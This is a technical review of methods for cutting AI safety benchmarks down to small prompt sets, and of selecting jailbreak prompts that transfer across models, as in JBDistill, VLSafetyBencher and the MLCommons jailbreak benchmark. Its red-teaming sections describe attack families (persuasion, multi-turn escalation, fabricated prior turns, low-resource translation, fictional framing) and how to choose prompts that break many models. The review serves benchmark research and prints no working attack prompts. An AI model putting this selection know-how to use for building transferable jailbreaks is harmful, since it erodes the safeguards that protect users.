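The most striking result comes from AIR-Bench, where adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.91 with six of the 5,694 prompts, though the six can differ from model to model. The best fixed set of six, from Anchor Points, reached 0.89. According to Spagliardi and colleagues, a fixed set can reach 0.90 with 99.8% fewer prompts, or roughly a dozen. Sets of this size can cover only a small fraction of the benchmark's 314 risk categories, however well they rank the models.

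On AIR-Bench, the advantage of careful selection over random choice shrinks quickly as more prompts are selected. With 38 prompts, marginal Fisher and Anchor Points reached 0.95 and random choice reached 0.93. By about 50 prompts, the methods were nearly level. The benchmark has only a few highly discriminating prompts. Once a method has selected those, it can add only ordinary ones, while a growing random sample picks up some of the highly discriminating ones by chance.

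On HarmBench, 17 random prompts ranked the models slightly better than 17 adaptive ones. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that low variation between models makes this benchmark easy to compress. That can't be the whole explanation, because models with similar scores are normally harder to rank. It may matter more that HarmBench prompts are fairly interchangeable, so a model that fails on one sample of them tends to fail on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested more models and measured error in estimating the full score instead of the ranking. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, ten adaptive prompts gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. Adaptive selection may therefore improve estimates of HarmBench scores even where it doesn't improve the ranking.

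Adaptive selection failed more clearly on SafetyBench. Random choice reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, sooner than any other method, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with over 3,000. Random prompts scored with the item response model also reached 0.97, so the fault lies in how the method chose prompts, not in how it scored them. The most likely cause is a shortage of data. With ten of the 29 models held out, the software had to estimate nearly 23,000 prompt parameters from the verdicts of 19 models. With so little data, many prompts will look highly discriminating by luck, and a method that selects for high discrimination will pick them first. The difficulty-balanced version, which has to spread its choices, did much better at 0.91. Adaptive selection also worked on WMDP, which had the same number of models but a ninth as many prompts.

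Even on SafetyBench, the methods based on item response theory beat random selection at very small subset sizes, scoring about 0.71 against 0.46 with 19 prompts. A builder therefore can't judge a method from its results at one subset size.

Spagliardi and colleagues propose a quick way to predict whether selection will beat random choice: divide the standard deviation of the prompts' discriminations by their mean. A high value means that a few prompts distinguish between models much better than the rest. The value was 0.92 on AIR-Bench and 0.61 on HarmBench, which fits the results. But SimpleSafetyTests had the lowest value, 0.46, and selection easily beat random choice there, so this is a rule of thumb at best.

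### Choosing by meaning alone

All the methods so far, except random choice, need verdicts from many earlier models, which a newly assembled pool doesn't have. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, choose prompts from their text instead. They convert each prompt into an embedding, together with its answer key or scoring criteria where these exist, and look for the subset A that best represents the whole pool V:

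$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}$$

Here w is the similarity between two prompts. Each prompt in the pool contributes its similarity to the closest prompt in the subset, and the aim is to maximize the total. This is called facility location, after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.

Suppose a pool has three requests for fake reviews, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and one request for a forged invoice, with a similarity of 0.1 to the others. Choosing one review request gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.9. Adding a second review request would raise the total to 3.0, while adding the invoice request would raise it to 3.8, so the software chooses the invoice request. Adding the best remaining prompt at each step guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible total.

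In a large pool, one central prompt is somewhat similar to almost every other, and after a few choices the total barely rises. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only each prompt's similarities to its closest neighbours and set the rest to zero. They chose the number of neighbours by checking against the scores of 12 models, so the full procedure still used some verdicts, though far fewer than item response theory needs.

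The evaluation covered 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and 18 models. With 80 prompts, the method's estimate of a model's overall score was off by 5.0% on average, compared with 8.4% for random choice. Errors within each of five subject areas were larger, at 14.1% for the method and 21.3% for random choice. Overestimates in one area cancel underestimates in another when they are averaged, so a builder who checks only the overall score would miss these larger errors. Choosing the hardest prompts did far worse, with errors of nearly 70%.

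Item response theory did poorly in this test, again because of the number of models. Yao and colleagues fitted it on different groups of models and compared which prompts came out as similar. The correlation between groups was as low as 0.30 on one benchmark and below 0.7 on many. Text embeddings don't depend on which models are available.

It's uncertain how far these results carry over to safety, because all 35 benchmarks test capabilities such as coding and mathematics. The error figures are also for scores, not rankings. Subsets can agree with one another without closely matching the full benchmark's ranking. In *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which also selects prompts by similarity, subsets of an instruction-following benchmark agreed closely with one another, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.82 with the full benchmark's.

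In attack prompts, a long disguise around the request distorts text similarity, as it does in the search for duplicates. It would be safer to apply facility location to the seed requests and then choose attack mechanisms separately.

*Scales++* (2025) selects questions by the mental skills they require, which makes it another option for pools without past verdicts. Using 0.25% of the questions on a public leaderboard, it predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2%. A safety version would need to select prompts by other traits, such as how explicit the harm is or how much expertise the response takes.

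### Whether safety is a single trait

The formula gives each model one θ, which assumes that a model safer in one respect is safer in all. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the ability of 134 models separately on each of eight benchmarks and looking for common factors behind the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They rejected a single factor but were less sure whether two or three fit the data better.

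They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and a similar benchmark, SORRY-Bench, are at one end of refusal strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, is at the other. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The contextual harm factor is more doubtful because it consists of AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two of the eight scored by matching text strings. They may correlate partly because they share a scoring method.

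A combined ranking can be much harder to reproduce when some of its benchmarks reward strictness and others penalize it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into one score and tried to reproduce its ranking with 25 adaptive prompts, reaching a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three benchmarks rewarded strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation for randomly selected prompts from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any selection method achieved. But the reversed average rewards over-refusal, so it is unsuitable for choosing a helpful model.

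Fitting each trait separately and reporting separate scores is better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed set of 25 prompts for each of their three factors. On held-out models, the sets reproduced the rankings with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random sets of the same size. Only the truthfulness set (0.83 compared with 0.67) was much better than a random one. Spagliardi and colleagues also fitted each benchmark separately, but a benchmark as broad as AIR-Bench may well measure several traits.

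### How much the parameters depend on the models

A prompt's estimated difficulty and discrimination can change with the group of models used to estimate them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept, on average, only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

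This happens because a prompt that divides the observed models perfectly has no finite best estimate of discrimination. A steeper curve always fits better. With few models, some prompts will divide them perfectly by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a prior that treats extreme values as unlikely, which raised the retained share to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. A builder should use such a prior and repeat the split-half check. Priors don't fully solve the problem, though, since Spagliardi and colleagues used them and still had trouble with SafetyBench.

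The benefit of selection also shrinks as the set grows. In tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, once the set reached 50 prompts, random choice matched or beat adaptive selection at estimating the full score on five of the eight benchmarks. This agrees with the crossover on AIR-Bench, so a builder who can run a few hundred prompts gains little from item response theory.

### Models stronger than those used for fitting

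A distilled set is most useful for testing new models, which may be safer than any of the development models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if every development model failed certain prompts, the software cannot rank those prompts by difficulty and gives them all about the same estimate. A new model that outperforms the development models will quickly move on to these prompts, where the estimates are least reliable. Builders make this worse if they discard prompts on which all the development models agreed, because some of those may be the ones that separate the next generation.

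*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods for estimating a new model's full benchmark score from its results on 50 questions, using 19 capability benchmarks. In one experiment, the new models were a random quarter of all the models available. In the other, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The figures below are average errors in percentage points.

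| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Random questions, corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from earlier models how results on the 50 questions relate to the full score. Among similar models, this cut the error by more than a third, even though the questions were chosen at random. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt therefore argue that careful question selection matters much less than good prediction. With stronger models, the learned relationship no longer held, and the error was nearly three times that of a plain average. Item response theory lost less accuracy but also did worse than the plain average.

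The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which starts from the plain average and corrects it for an unusually hard or easy sample. Suppose a new model responds safely to 80% of 50 random prompts from a pool of 1,000, and predictions based on earlier models were 70% for those 50 prompts and 74% for the other 950. The sample was apparently 4 points harder than the rest, so the estimate rises by 0.95 × 4 points to 83.8%. If the predictions are poor, the correction helps little, but it doesn't introduce a systematic error in large samples. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks with stronger models, but its advantage was modest and had almost disappeared by 200 questions.

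In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) answered part of this criticism by showing that careful selection can still help. They choose questions that predict the total score well without duplicating one another, then use a form of regression that also includes pairs of questions. With 30 or more earlier models, this method beat regression on random questions for benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. It remained the best method overall when they held out whole model families, but it tended to underestimate the best models and overestimate the worst. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using such subsets on models far outside the original range. For stronger models, they too found that a corrected average worked best.

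These experiments measured errors in scores, which may exaggerate the problem for rankings. If a method underestimates every strong model by ten points, their order stays the same. The experiments also tested capabilities, which usually improve in newer models, whereas a more capable model can be more or less safe than its predecessor. The safety studies don't show whether rankings hold for newer models, because Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both chose their held-out models at random, so these came from the same generations as the development models. A builder can test this on an existing table of verdicts by fitting the parameters on models released before a certain date and checking the ranking of later ones.

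### When each method is worth its cost

Fitting an item response model takes little compute. Spagliardi and colleagues ran their whole analysis on ordinary processors in one to two hours. Collecting the table of verdicts is more expensive. They took the results for four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and spent about $100 to run 29 models on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Long responses that need a judge would cost more.

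Building the AIR-Bench table from scratch would require running 82 models on 5,694 prompts each. A six-prompt adaptive test would save that many responses after 83 more models, compared with running the full benchmark on each. Compared with 38 random prompts, which rank the models about equally well, it saves only 32 responses per model, so saving the same total would take about 14,600 more models. Item response theory therefore makes sense mainly when someone else has already published the verdicts, or when each new verdict is very expensive, as with expert human judges.

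*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) introduces a method that predicts scores from stored responses even if earlier models didn't all answer the same prompts. This may let builders combine results from several past evaluations instead of rerunning them.

If verdicts from 70 or more models are available and the set has to stay below about 50 prompts, marginal Fisher is a sensible default for a fixed set, with Anchor Points as a check. Adaptive selection is better for quick, repeated estimates of one model's overall safety, for example during training, when nobody needs to compare individual responses. With only 20 or 30 models and thousands of prompts, the parameters are too unreliable to choose prompts by, and a random sample drawn evenly from each category is safer. Facility location is worth trying on a new pool with no verdicts, if the builder later checks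 its ranking against a full run on a few models. For a one-off comparison, or a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, running everything is simplest.

When the new models are likely to be much safer than the old ones, the builder should use as large a random sample as the budget allows, with the AIPW correction if past verdicts exist. It is also prudent to include some random prompts in any set chosen by other means. If the random prompts rank new models differently than the selected prompts do, by more than chance would explain, the parameters are probably out of date and need refitting.

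## Choosing prompts that succeed against many models

Red-teamers want prompts that draw harmful responses from many models, including models they have never tested. JBDistill, which Zhang and colleagues present in *Jailbreak Distillation*, selects such prompts. It assumes that a prompt that works on several development models will usually work on others.

### How JBDistill builds a set

The method has five steps:

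1. The builder takes 200 seed requests from HarmBench, which span seven categories of harm.
2. Software runs existing attack methods on every seed request, using four small open models as targets: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. These are the development models.
3. All the attack prompts go into a candidate pool, each paired with its seed request.
4. The development models respond to the candidates, and a judge marks each response as harmful or not.
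5. A selection rule uses these verdicts to choose 500 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues built separate single-turn and multi-turn sets in this way, using four attack methods for each. The single-turn methods use persuasion, repeated rewriting, learned strategies and reasoning from the target's feedback. The multi-turn methods spread an attack over a conversation by splitting up the request, inventing a scenario, escalating gradually or fabricating earlier exchanges. All eight methods produce readable text, so the pool excludes attacks that rely on strings of meaningless characters.

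The second step can be slow. For one attack method, running half of the published procedure for learning strategies would have taken over seven days on a data-centre processor, so the researchers shortened it further.

### Four measures of a set

Zhang and colleagues score each finished set on held-out models. One measure is separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. The other three are new here:

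- Effectiveness is the attack success rate averaged over the held-out models.

- Coverage is the share of seed requests with at least one prompt in the set, whether or not that prompt works.
- Versatility is the share of seed requests on which the set breaks a given model at least once, averaged over the held-out models.

Measuring coverage and versatility helps avoid choosing a narrow set of prompts. If all 500 prompts disguised the same seed request and all worked, effectiveness would be 100%, but coverage and versatility would each be 0.5%.

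### Three selection rules

*Rank by success* counts how many development models each prompt breaks and keeps the prompts with the highest counts.

*Best per goal* ("goal" is the paper's word for a seed request) goes through the seed requests in turn. For each one, it picks the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that request. It repeats this until the set is full.

*Combined selection* takes the most successful prompt for each seed request and fills the remaining places by rank.

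The table below shows invented results for six prompts based on three seed requests, X, Y and Z. A 1 means the model gave a harmful response. The builder can keep up to four prompts.

| Prompt | Seed request | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Models broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
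| 5 | Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rank by success takes prompt 4, then prompts 1 and 5, then prompt 2. It leaves out request Z.

Best per goal selects prompts 1, 4 and 6 in its first round. When it returns to request X, prompt 1 has already broken models A, B and C. Prompt 2 would break no other models, so the rule selects prompt 3, which breaks model D.

Combined selection also starts with prompts 1, 4 and 6, then adds prompt 5 because it has the highest remaining count.

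| Rule | Prompts chosen | Effectiveness | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by success | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 75% | 58% | 67% |
| Best per goal | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 56% | 75% | 100% |
| Combined selection | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 67% | 100% |

These figures come from the same four models that guided the choice. In a real test, the builder would calculate them on held-out models.

### Single-turn results

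Zhang and colleagues tested the single-turn sets on ten held-out models, including GPT-4o and o1. The table also shows results for plain HarmBench requests and for the persuasion attack alone, without selecting prompts by success.

| Set | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Persuasion attack alone | 69.9% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 98.5% |
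| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Rank by success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best per goal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Combined selection | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

Ranking by success beat random choice by nearly 29 percentage points. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because the pool mixes strong and weak attack methods. Using the persuasion attack alone would reach 69.9%, so the rest of the pipeline adds about 12 points.

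Rank by success barely improves on random selection in versatility. Its set broke the average model on about 134 of the 200 seed requests, compared with about 133 for the random set. The extra successes therefore came from having more working prompts for about the same number of requests, and the set left out 45 requests entirely. Engineers would get more examples of each weakness without learning about more weaknesses.

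Combined selection is a better default for finding failures. It scores 14 points higher than rank by success on versatility and 1.5 points lower on effectiveness.

High scores reduce separability. On the rank-by-success set, for example, the attack success rate was 90.2% against Gemma 2 27B and 93.8% against Llama 3.1 70B. With 500 prompts, the 95% intervals are about 87.6% to 92.8% and 91.7% to 95.9%. They overlap, so the pair doesn't count as separated.

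Separability is a strict measure, however. The usual test of the difference between those two models gives 3.6 points, plus or minus about 3.4, which just excludes zero. But both calculations treat the 500 prompts as independent, although they are disguised versions of only 155 seed requests, so the true margins are probably wider.

Small differences in separability mean little, because one pair out of 45 is 2.2 points. Best-per-goal selection separated only one pair fewer than random choice.

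### Multi-turn results

Each entry in the multi-turn set is an unfinished conversation that can include replies from a development model. The tested model receives these replies as if they were its own and writes only the final reply. This keeps the test identical for every model, but a model that would have refused earlier in the conversation cannot do so.

The borrowed replies could also make a conversation work best on the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues checked this for one attack method by running its conversations on all four development models, and found no notable advantage on the original model.

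| Multi-turn set | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 46.0% | 68.9% | 59.5% | 90.5% |
| Rank by success | 77.5% | 71.1% | 76.1% | 89.5% |
| Best per goal | 64.0% | 62.2% | 85.5% | 100% |
| Combined selection | 78.1% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 100% |

Combined selection did best on effectiveness and separability and came close to the best on versatility. It was slightly more effective than rank by success, although rank by success always has the highest possible success rate on the development models. Success on four development models is evidently a useful but inexact guide to success on other models.

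Best per goal separated the fewest pairs here, after performing close to random choice in the single-turn test. This is possibly because it selects prompts that break the models earlier prompts failed to break, which pulls the models' scores together. In the invented table, the four models score 75%, 50%, 50% and 50% under best per goal, and 100%, 100%, 75% and 25% under rank by success. A builder can't assume that a rule that separates models well on one pool will also do so on another.

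### Removing a model family

A prompt set chosen using Llama and Gemma models might be unfairly hard on other models in those families. To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed each family from the development models, rebuilt the single-turn set using the rank-by-success method, and retested the other models in that family. In the table, first place is the safest of the ten models.

| Removed family | Held-out relative | Attack success before | After | Rank before | After |
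|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% | 6th | 6th |
| Llama | Llama3-8B-RR | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1st | 1st |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% | 5th | 4th |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 8th | 8th |

The changes are small, and the researchers conclude that there is no evidence of significant bias. All four changes are in the direction that bias would predict, but removing development models can also weaken the set against every model. The comparison covers only relatives of the removed family, so distinguishing a family effect from a general one would require the changes for unrelated models.

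The overall ranking was also fairly stable. Removing the Llama models reversed the order of three of the 45 pairs, and removing Gemma or OLMo reversed two. The original set had 13 pairs with overlapping intervals, so two or three reversals could easily be due to chance.

### What the set does not test

Zhang and colleagues state that every evaluation model had an attack success rate above 60%, but this refers only to the 13 models in a separate test of how well the set generalises. Llama3-8B-RR, which had a rate of 7%, was not in that test. It was one of the ten models in the main experiments, and the other nine were in both groups. The ten average 81.8%, so the nine without Llama3-8B-RR must average about 90%.

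Llama3-8B-RR is a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it would otherwise produce something harmful. Only 35 of the 500 prompts succeeded against it. All four development models had ordinary safety training, so results on them gave no information about which prompts might get past this defence. The low success rate may mean that the model is very safe, or that the prompt pool doesn't cover its weaknesses.

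A builder who expects to test hardened models should include one among the development models. Its effect on which prompts are chosen depends on the selection rule. Under rank by success, a hardened model adds at most one to a prompt's count, so it may hardly affect the choice. Best per goal would select specifically for prompts that break it.

The development models were also small and already dated when the paper appeared in 2025. They were enough to find prompts that broke larger, newer models of that time, but the experiments can't show whether the same prompts work on later generations. Researchers can rerun the pipeline with newer models and attacks, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding either made the set more effective.

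All the seed requests are in English, so the results don't show how models behave in other languages. The set also has no harmless requests, so it can't detect over-refusal. This seems to affect one development model, Llama 2 7B. Its attack success rate was relatively low, which the researchers attribute to its general caution, and earlier work had found that it often refuses harmless requests.

### How selection collects the judge's mistakes

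Selecting prompts by success also selects prompts that the judge wrongly marks as successful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts work, and the judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The judge is right 90% of the time, but it passes 90 prompts that work and 90 that don't, so half of the selected prompts are useless.

Requiring success on several models can help. If the working prompts work on every model and the judge's errors on different models are independent, the share of duds among the selected prompts is

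$$\frac{(1-w)f^k}{w\,t^k + (1-w)f^k}$$

where w is the share of candidates that work, t is the share of harmful responses the judge catches, f is the share of harmless responses it wrongly passes, and k is the number of models on which a prompt must succeed. With two models, 81 working prompts and 9 duds remain, so the share of duds falls from 50% to 10%.

If the judge gets the same duds wrong on both models, adding the second model makes no difference and the share stays at 50%. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, in which the judge gets 45 of the 900 duds wrong on every model and its errors on the rest are independent from one model to the next.

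| Models a prompt must break | Independent errors | Half of the false passes shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% duds | 50% duds | 50% duds |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 41% | 50% |

In the middle column, the share of duds rises slightly from two models to four because the 45 shared errors always remain, while each extra model is another chance for the judge to miss a prompt that works.

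Testing the finished set on held-out models won't expose prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successful if the same judge scores the new responses. It will make the same mistakes, and the set will appear to transfer well.

The result on Llama3-8B-RR limits how far this could have affected JBDistill. A prompt that the judge counted as a success whatever the model replied would also have succeeded against this hardened model, and only 35 prompts (7%) did. But the judge can also wrongly count a dud as a success when the model gives a cooperative, harmless reply. A hardened model may not give such a reply, so the 7% figure doesn't rule out duds of this kind.

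Chance successes are a particular problem for seed requests for which no prompt works. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge with a 1% false-pass rate has a 39.5% chance of passing at least one of 50 unsuccessful attempts. Best per goal selects a prompt for every seed request, so coverage would be 100% even though its picks for the hardest requests are especially likely to be false successes.

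### Evidence that judges share mistakes across models

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models, with 50 AdvBench requests per model. They scored the responses with three judges: a keyword check that counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, a fine-tuned classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B with a written scoring guide.

One attack translates the request into a language with little training data and translates the response back into English. The keyword check gave it a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight attacks. Qwen3 gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The gap was similar on every model:

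| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide | 2% | 6% | 0% |

The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help. A builder who selected prompts with the keyword check would probably keep most of the prompts that produced them, even if each prompt had to succeed on all three models.

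A judge can also exclude a whole attack family from the set. The fine-tuned classifier found no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while Qwen3 counted 56 out of 150. If the classifier had chosen the prompts, the set would have contained none from that family, and readers could not have detected the omission from the set's effectiveness score.

Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3's scores against human labels, so they aren't a reliable count of true successes. They also used Qwen3 to help write the persuasion prompts, the attack it scored highest. The translated responses are stronger evidence because people read them.

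The study also gave the judges many chances to find a success by having Llama 2 7B answer each of the 50 plain requests 100 times. The keyword check found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%. One author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Some of the successes were real, but the keyword check more than doubled their apparent number.

The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests initially scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional-scenario attack scored 32% with one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses and gave the rewriting attack one line of search instead of five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional-scenario attack 66%.

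A candidate pool can have the same imbalance. In JBDistill, each model used for the persuasion attack wrote five variants of each seed request, whereas the reasoning attack produced one prompt per request in each run. An attack with more candidates has more chances to succeed, and also more chances to be wrongly judged successful. The final single-turn set still drew fairly evenly on the attack methods, but a builder should check this balance before and after selection.

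Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A judge was also much less accurate than usual on responses that all the others had misjudged.

That result doesn't mean that judges are close to guessing on all responses, because people labelled only those that a first judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded nearly all the easy refusals. The researchers then balanced the data so that half the responses were harmful. But a builder who selects prompts by success also ends up with responses that one judge has already marked as harmful, so the finding is directly relevant here.

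The errors can also distort comparisons between models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn jailbreak benchmark, measured agreement between the judge Llama Guard and people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 on responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 on those from Qwen3 8B. The attack success rates from two other judges differed by about 30 points on both Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Differences this large could easily change which pairs of models a prompt set appears to separate.

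### Checking the judge after selection

JBDistill's single-turn judge uses instructions from *AdvPrefix* (2024), which tested them on 800 hand-labelled responses. Judgments made with these instructions matched the human labels slightly more often than those of other common judges. Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B, with Llama 3.3 70B because the older one was among the models they were testing. This was sensible, but the two models are closely related, and the original accuracy figures may not hold exactly for the new judge.

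They checked the multi-turn judge by having three experts label 100 conversations. The experts agreed unanimously on 91, and the judge matched all of those verdicts. It also matched the majority on seven of the other nine, for an overall accuracy of 98%. That is reassuring, but the invented pool shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. The judge's precision on the prompts that survived selection would be more useful. Precision is the share of responses the judge marks as harmful that really are harmful.

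A builder can estimate precision by having people read a random sample of the responses scored as successful, with enough from each attack method and model to reveal differences. If 20 of 100 sampled responses are harmless, precision is about 80%, and a measured attack success rate of 60% falls to 48%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this correction and reports that, for one small model, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

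Multiplying by precision removes false successes but doesn't restore harmful responses that the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the expected measured rate that accounts for both kinds of error. Rearranged, it gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses (t) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones as harmful (f). A measured success rate of 81.8% then corresponds to a true rate of about 90%, and a measured rate of 7% to about 2%. The relative error is much larger for the safer model because most of its apparent failures are mistakes by the judge. The builder needs separate values of t and f for each model.

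It also helps to select prompts with one judge and compute the final scores with a different kind of judge. An ineffective prompt then scores well only if both judges get it wrong. The benefit depends on how much the judges' errors differ, so this doesn't replace the human check.

### Balancing success against separation

A builder can also write the competing aims into one formula instead of choosing between fixed rules. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, do this for models that take both images and text. Their system, VLSafetyBencher, starts from about 300,000 images, generates questions to go with them, and uses a selection agent to choose 4,000 image-and-question pairs. The agent adds one pair at a time, always taking the one with the highest score:

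$$C = 0.5\,C_{\text{sep}} + 0.3\,C_{\text{harm}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{div}}$$

The separability term depends on p, the share of a group of models that give a harmful response:

$$C_{\text{sep}} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

As with DISCO, an even split between the models scores highest, at 1, and full agreement scores lowest, at 0. The harmfulness term is the average probability, according to three judges, that the models' responses are harmful. The diversity term is higher for a pair that spreads the selection more evenly across categories and differs from the pairs already chosen.

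If the judges are certain of their verdicts, the harmfulness term equals p, and the sum of the first two terms is highest when a pair breaks about 60% of the models. With four models, a pair that breaks one, two, three or four of them scores 0.48, 0.65, 0.63 or 0.30 respectively, so a pair that breaks all four scores lower than a pair that breaks only one.

In the invented table, these scores select prompts 2, 1 and 5. Prompts 3 and 6 tie for the last place in the set, and the tie goes to prompt 6 for diversity because no other prompt covers request Z. Models A to D then have attack success rates of 100%, 75%, 50% and 0%, so the set can be used to rank all four. But it doesn't reveal that model D is vulnerable to prompts 3 and 4. Ranking by success selected prompt 4 first.

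The real benchmark shows a large effect of selection:

| Benchmark | Average attack success | Average deviation between models | Gap between safest and least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafetyBencher | 39.2% | 15.0 points | 70.0 points |
| VLSafetyBencher without the selection agent | 20.8% | 5.2 points | 40.4 points |
| SafeBench (built by people) | 22.8% | 8.3 points | 54.3 points |
| AutoBencher (automated) | 39.3% | 7.6 points | 50.3 points |

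VLSafetyBencher and AutoBencher have almost the same average success rate, but VLSafetyBencher spreads the models' rates about twice as widely. So harmfulness and separation between models can rise together when the starting average is low. The conflict between them becomes serious once most prompts succeed against most models, as in the single-turn JBDistill set.

Zhu and colleagues chose the selection models at random. If some were also among the 35 models in the final evaluation, part of the spread could come from fitting the benchmark to those models. JBDistill's test on held-out models gives firmer evidence on this point. Selection took more than half of the week that VLSafetyBencher needed to build the benchmark, because each candidate needs responses from several models and verdicts from three judges.

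The diversity term seems to have had little effect. The benchmark's diversity score was 83.1% with the selection agent and 82.8% without it. A builder who needs the set to cover every harm category or seed request should make that coverage a firm requirement, as best per goal and combined selection do, because the other terms can outweigh a diversity term with a small weight.

An unreliable judge can inflate the separability term. If every model gives a harmless but ambiguous response and the judge passes half of them at random, the pair gets the highest possible separability score. Averaging three judges reduces these random errors, but two of the three used here are versions of Llama Guard and may well make the same mistakes. Item response theory offers some protection because prompts with random verdicts should receive low discrimination values.

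## A worked case: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026, is a useful case because Maple and colleagues describe how they cut about 12,000 prompts to 264 seed requests and which errors they found along the way. Testers send a model each seed request undisguised and then in disguised versions, each as a single exchange, and compare how often the responses are unsafe.

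### From 12,000 prompts to 264 seed requests

The candidate pool is the public practice set of AILuminate, a general safety benchmark that Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AILUMINATE*. Starting there gave the jailbreak benchmark a definition of harm that many organisations had already agreed on. Maple and colleagues used eleven of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories. They dropped specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, because a disclaimer is enough to make such a response acceptable, and someone using a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer.

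MLCommons first ran the prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew at least two unsafe responses. If no model responds unsafely, the request may not be harmful, and a single unsafe response could be a quirk of one model. However, this rule also discards harmful requests that nearly every model refuses. A developer would especially want to know whether an attack could get models to comply with those requests.

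Within each hazard, they then ranked the remaining prompts by the number of safe responses and kept the top 75. A request that most models already answer is a poor test of an attack, because there is little safe behaviour to overcome. Together, the two rules favour prompts that only just qualify. A prompt with exactly two unsafe responses has ten safe ones, the most any remaining prompt can have, so it ranks at the top.

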